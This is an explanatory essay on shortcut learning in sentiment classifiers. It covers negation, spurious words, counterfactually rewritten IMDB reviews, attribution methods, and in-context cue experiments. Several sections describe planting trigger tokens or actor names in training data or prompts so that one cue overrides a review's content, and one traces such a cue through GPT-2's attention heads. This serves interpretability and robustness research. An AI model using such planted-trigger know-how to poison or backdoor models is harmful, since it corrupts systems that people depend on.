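Suppose a classifier adds up word scores, with "good" at 2 and "bad" at −2. "Not" must then score below −2 to make "not good" negative, but above 2 to make "not bad" positive. Changing the adjectives' scores doesn't help, because "not" would still have to lower the total in one phrase and raise it in the other. If "not" is more common in unfavourable reviews, the classifier will learn a negative score for it. It can then get "not good" right, but it will score "not bad" as more negative than "bad".

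The sentiment of an opinion word can depend on context too. Wang and Culotta point out that "joke" is positive in a sentence about someone who tells funny jokes and negative in "This movie is a joke".

### Sorting the words automatically

Wang and Culotta also tried to separate the two kinds of word with a program. For each sentence that contains a given word, the program finds the most similar context in a sentence without it, by comparing BERT's vectors for the surrounding words. It then averages the difference between the two labels:

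τ = (1/*N*) Σ (*y* − *y*\*)

Here *y* is the label of a sentence with the word, *y*\* is the label of its match, and *N* is the number of sentences with the word. Each label is 1 or −1. The program matched "it's refreshing to see a movie that", from a positive sentence, with "it's rare to see a movie that", from a negative one, so that pair adds 2 to the sum for "refreshing". It also matched "under the direction of spielberg" with "under the direction of kevin". Both sentences were positive, so that pair adds 0 to the sum for "spielberg".

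Many words have no close match in a small dataset, so Wang and Culotta trained a second classifier on τ and other measures, such as how similar the matches were. Given a random pair of one accompanying word and one genuine word, the classifier rated the accompanying word more likely to be spurious about 78% of the time for film reviews and 66% for Kindle reviews, compared with 50% for guessing.

They then removed the suspect words from the sentiment classifier. On sentences where those words pointed to the wrong label, such as negative ones with "spielberg", its score on the same kind of ranking measure rose by up to 20 points for film reviews and 30 for Kindle reviews. Where the words pointed to the right label, the score fell by about 20 points. These sentences were more common, so the overall score fell. A classifier can therefore score higher on an ordinary test by using words that only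 accompany the label.

### Reviews rewritten to reverse the verdict

People can also separate words that carry the sentiment from words that only accompany it by editing the text. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, asked crowdworkers to rewrite IMDB film reviews so that the opposite label applied, without making unnecessary changes, and ended up with 2,440 pairs of reviews. One worker changed "3 stars out of 10" to "8 stars out of 10". Another turned a fantastic underwater world into one that was "supposed to be fantastic". The genre usually stayed the same, so a panned horror film was still a horror film in the favourable version.

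Kaushik and colleagues trained five classifiers on 1,707 original reviews, then again on those reviews plus their rewritten versions:

| Model | Trained on originals: original test | Trained on originals: rewritten test | Trained on both: original test | Trained on both: rewritten test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Support vector machine | 80.0% | 51.0% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 74.9% | 47.3% | 86.1% | 91.2% |
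| BiLSTM | 79.3% | 55.7% | 81.5% | 92.0% |
| LSTM with ELMo | 81.9% | 66.7% | 85.0% | 92.0% |
| BERT | 87.4% | 82.2% | 88.5% | 95.1% |

The support vector machine is a linear classifier that adds up word scores, and ELMo is a pretrained model older than BERT. A classifier that used only the unedited words would get exactly one version in each pair right, like a model that ignored the claim in the mirrored ARCT test, so its accuracies on the two versions would add up to 100%. The support vector machine's add up to 131%, so it got both versions right in at least 31% of pairs. BERT did so in at least 70%. Even the simplest models therefore responded to some of the words that carried the opinion, and BERT responded to them much more reliably.

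The drop on rewritten reviews reflects more than reliance on accompanying words. A classifier that adds up word scores can misclassify "supposed to be fantastic" even though "fantastic" does express praise, because, as with "not good", it scores each word without accounting for how the others change its meaning.

Kaushik and colleagues isolated the accompanying words better in another experiment. They took the original training reviews, deleted the passages that workers had edited, trained new classifiers on what was left, and tested them on complete original reviews. The support vector machine scored 57.8%, Naive Bayes 59.1% and the BiLSTM 60.2%, so the remaining words carried some information about the label. BERT scored 49.2%, which is no better than guessing.

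Training on both versions also changed which words had weight in the linear model. These words had predicted a label in the original reviews but stopped doing so after the combined training:

- **Positive:** "romantic", "will", "my", "has", "especially", "life", "works", "both", "it", "its", "lives" and "gives".
- **Negative:** "horror", "own", "jesus", "cannot", "even", "instead", "minutes", "your", "effort", "script", "seems" and "something".

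A word like "horror" that stays in both versions of a review occurs once with each label, as in the mirrored ARCT set. Kaushik and colleagues say workers never edited these words because they were irrelevant to the verdict. That can't be quite right, since their own count lists "even" among the words workers most often added and removed.

Their lists also show why "not" is hard to classify. "Never" and "nothing" were among the ten words that workers most often deleted to make a negative review positive, so these words were often part of the criticism. Yet "cannot" is on the list of words that lost their weight. A reviewer might write "I cannot recommend it" or "I cannot recommend it highly enough", so "cannot" alone isn't enough to tell whether the review is positive or negative.

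The combined training also helped on other kinds of review. On Amazon product reviews, BERT scored 85.1% after training on both versions and 80.0% after training on the same number of original reviews. The BiLSTM gained more, rising from 65.9% to 82.7%, though the ELMo model lost slightly. The gains on product reviews suggest that the original training had given weight to words that mattered only in film reviews.

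### Why researchers plant words

Rewriting shows which words people think matter, but not which words a model used for a particular answer. Attribution methods are meant to identify those words by scoring each word's importance, but they often disagree. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score from one method, the lowest from two others and a middling score from a fourth. Nobody can tell which method is right without knowing what the model did.

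Planting a cue gives a known answer to compare them with. Bastings and colleagues inserted invented tokens into copies of real texts and let the token alone determine the new label, whatever the text said. They added these copies to the original training data, which made it 20% larger. Two checks then established that the model used the token:

1. A model trained with the planted tokens must score close to 100% on new texts whose labels depend on the token. The lowest score was 99.7%.
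2. A model trained without them must score at chance on the same texts. All of these models scored 50%.

The second check rules out the possibility that other words revealed the label. On ordinary test data, the planted tokens lowered average accuracy by at most 0.6 points, so they would have been almost undetectable from a normal test score.

A good attribution method should rank the planted tokens highest. The table shows the share of top-ranked tokens in SST-2 film reviews that were planted. A single token determines the label in the "one token" columns, and the order of two tokens determines it in the "ordered pair" columns.

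| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, ordered pair | LSTM, one token | LSTM, ordered pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient length | 99% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Gradient times input | 29% | 31% | 100% | 92% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 71% | 100% | 71% |
| LIME | 98% | 77% | 100% | 85% |

The first method takes the length of the gradient, ‖∇*f*‖, which measures how strongly the model's output responds to small changes in a word's vector *x*. The second takes the dot product of the gradient and the vector, ∇*f* · *x*. Integrated gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. LIME hides random sets of words and fits a linear model to the resulting predictions.

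No method was best for both models. Gradient length found nearly every planted token in BERT but only half of the ordered pairs in the LSTM, while gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. When Bastings and colleagues averaged the gradient's components instead of taking its length, the share of planted single tokens found in BERT fell from 99% to a little over 40%. Each result comes from one training run, but gaps this large are unlikely to be chance.

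Real words can serve as planted cues if the data contain no counterexamples. Bastings and colleagues mention "not" as a possible cue for negative reviews, provided that no positive review contains it. Meeting that condition would mean removing every positive review with a phrase like "not bad", and a model could learn from those reviews how "not" changes the meaning of other words.

### An actor's name inside GPT-2

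Names are a more natural choice, because a reviewer could mention any actor in a good or a bad review. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, replaced actors' names in two-sentence extracts from IMDB reviews. One "Good" actor appeared only in positive training reviews and one "Bad" actor only in negative ones. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 24,862 extracts, with the cue in just 0.3% of them. Each test review came in three versions:

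| Review | With the Good actor | With the original actor | With the Bad actor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 96.8% | 84.1% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 33.4% | 69.9% | 87.4% |

A name that pointed to the wrong label lowered accuracy by 33 points on average. When Eshuijs and colleagues put the cue in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review with a misleading name. With the cue in 0.1% of reviews and pointing to the right label 80% of the time, accuracy fell by about four points.

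They then used path patching to trace the effect of the Bad actor's name through the model. They ran the model on a positive review containing that name, and again on the same review with a neutral name of the same length. They reran the first version, but replaced one component's output with its output from the second. If the prediction moved back towards "positive", that component had been passing on the effect of the name.

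Each layer of GPT-2 has several attention heads. Head 11.2, in the last layer, had the largest effect, and two heads in the layer before had smaller effects. Head 11.2 paid more attention to the planted name than to neutral names. It moved information that favoured one label to the end of the prompt, where GPT-2 chooses its answer. Earlier parts of the network, especially the first feed-forward layer, had already added information about the actor at the position of the name.

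Eshuijs and colleagues describe this as a decision made before the model has processed the whole review. In GPT-2, each position can use only the text up to that point, so what the head takes from the name can't reflect the opinion that follows. But the final answer can draw on the rest of the review, and with the Bad actor's name the model still got 54% of positive reviews right.

Two further tests support this account. In one model, the Bad actor lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 83.1% to 63.5%. When the researchers kept a neutral name in the text but copied in the activity of the traced components from the Bad actor's version, accuracy fell to 72.1%, over half of the full effect. When they switched off the heads that most influenced the label, the average drop from misleading names shrank from 30 points to six, while accuracy with the original names changed by less than one point.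 Nearly all of the remaining drop came from the Good actor in negative reviews, which still lowered accuracy by 11 points. The traced heads therefore account for much of the shortcut, but other parts of the model also contribute.

### Cues in the examples of a prompt

A prompted model can pick up a planted cue without any training. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, gave models four labelled reviews in a prompt and added a cue to the end of those with one of the labels. The cue was either a common word or the sentence "This is a shortcut." They then added it to test reviews with the opposite label. These are the results for OPT, a family of open models from Meta, with the drops in percentage points:

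| Parameters | Film reviews: ordinary accuracy | Drop, word | Drop, sentence | Product reviews: ordinary accuracy | Drop, word | Drop, sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 billion | 90.1% | 5.8 | 21.8 | 90.1% | 7.8 | 49.8 |
| 2.7 billion | 86.1% | 0.8 | 27.4 | 89.3% | 3.8 | 58.6 |
| 6.7 billion | 93.5% | 8.5 | 23.6 | 89.0% | 5.4 | 49.2 |
| 13 billion | 96.0% | 20.6 | 33.7 | 92.3% | 24.4 | 34.6 |

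Adding the cue only to the prompt, or only to the test reviews, usually changed accuracy by less than five points. The large drops therefore came from the link between cue and label. One example was enough to create this link, and in prompts with eight examples, putting the cue in one example lowered accuracy more than putting it in four.

Tang and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on such cues. The results for the single word fit this conclusion, since the largest model lost the most on both datasets. The results for the sentence are mixed, because the largest model lost the least on product reviews.

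Labels in a prompt can mislead a model even when the reviews contain no planted word. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested three models of up to eight billion parameters with prompts whose eight examples all had the same label, using test items from the other class. Accuracy on sentiment was 84 to 100 points lower than with balanced labels, though the models had no instruction tuning and there were only ten test items per class. The result shows that a prompted model may follow the examples' labels rather than any word in the text, so a study of word cues has to keep the labels balanced.

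More capable models are still vulnerable to misleading examples, at least on other tasks. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested models with examples that followed a rule that contradicted reality. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the most resistant of them, gave answers that matched reality 50% of the time and the examples 40% of the time. Excluding answers that matched neither, it followed reality 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 45% for the other models.

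### From planted cues to natural ones

A model that follows a planted cue may not treat a weaker, naturally occurring one in the same way. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, work out how much a cue should affect a model that has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly. If the cue depends only on the label, and not on the rest of the text, then

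log-odds of "positive" = log-odds from the content + λ

λ = log [ *p*(cue | positive) / *p*(cue | negative) ]

Suppose the content of a review makes "negative" nine times as likely as "positive", a probability of 90%, and that positive and negative reviews are equally common in training. Mentioning an actor whose reviews are 60% positive multiplies the odds of "positive" by 1.5, which lowers the probability of "negative" to 86%. If the actor's reviews are 80% positive, it falls to 69%, so the answer is still "negative" in both cases. But if the actor appears only in positive reviews, λ has no upper limit, and the best rule for the training data is to answer "positive" whatever else the review says.

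The invented tokens used by Bastings and colleagues and the names in the main experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues were cues of this extreme kind. These experiments show that one word can override the rest of the text in a model's decision, but not that "seagal" does so, since it also appears in some favourable reviews.

The difference in strength remains even when the cue comes from real text. For one experiment, *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) made a cue by selecting restaurant reviews instead of inserting words. The training data kept only positive reviews that mentioned the ambiance and negative reviews that didn't, so a mention of ambiance predicted the label perfectly.

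Natural cues also come with other words. Reviews that mention Seagal probably mention fights and explosions too, and a model might respond to those instead of the name. "Not" fits the formula worst, because its effect depends on the words around it. It makes "good" unfavourable and "bad" favourable, so no single λ can describe its effect.

To show that a model uses a natural cue, researchers therefore have to test that cue. Ravuru and Srivastava found no reliance on the sentiment cues they tested, but most of those were opinion words. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, tested names in 16 prompted models. They wrote sentences whose correct label did not depend on the name in them, then swapped in the names of politicians, countries and companies. Across tasks that included sentiment, the models gave more favourable labels to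 left-wing politicians than to right-wing ones, and to Western companies than to others. The effect was stronger in larger models and weaker in instruction-tuned ones.

These associations came from the models' ordinary training, so the study is better evidence about natural accompanying words than any test with a planted cue. It is weaker evidence of how much those words matter. For each sentence, Elbouanani and colleagues subtract the average score over all names from each name's score and divide by the standard deviation. A name that shifts the model's probabilities by a fraction of a percentage point can get a high score if the other names shift them even less, so the scores don't show how often a name changed the label.
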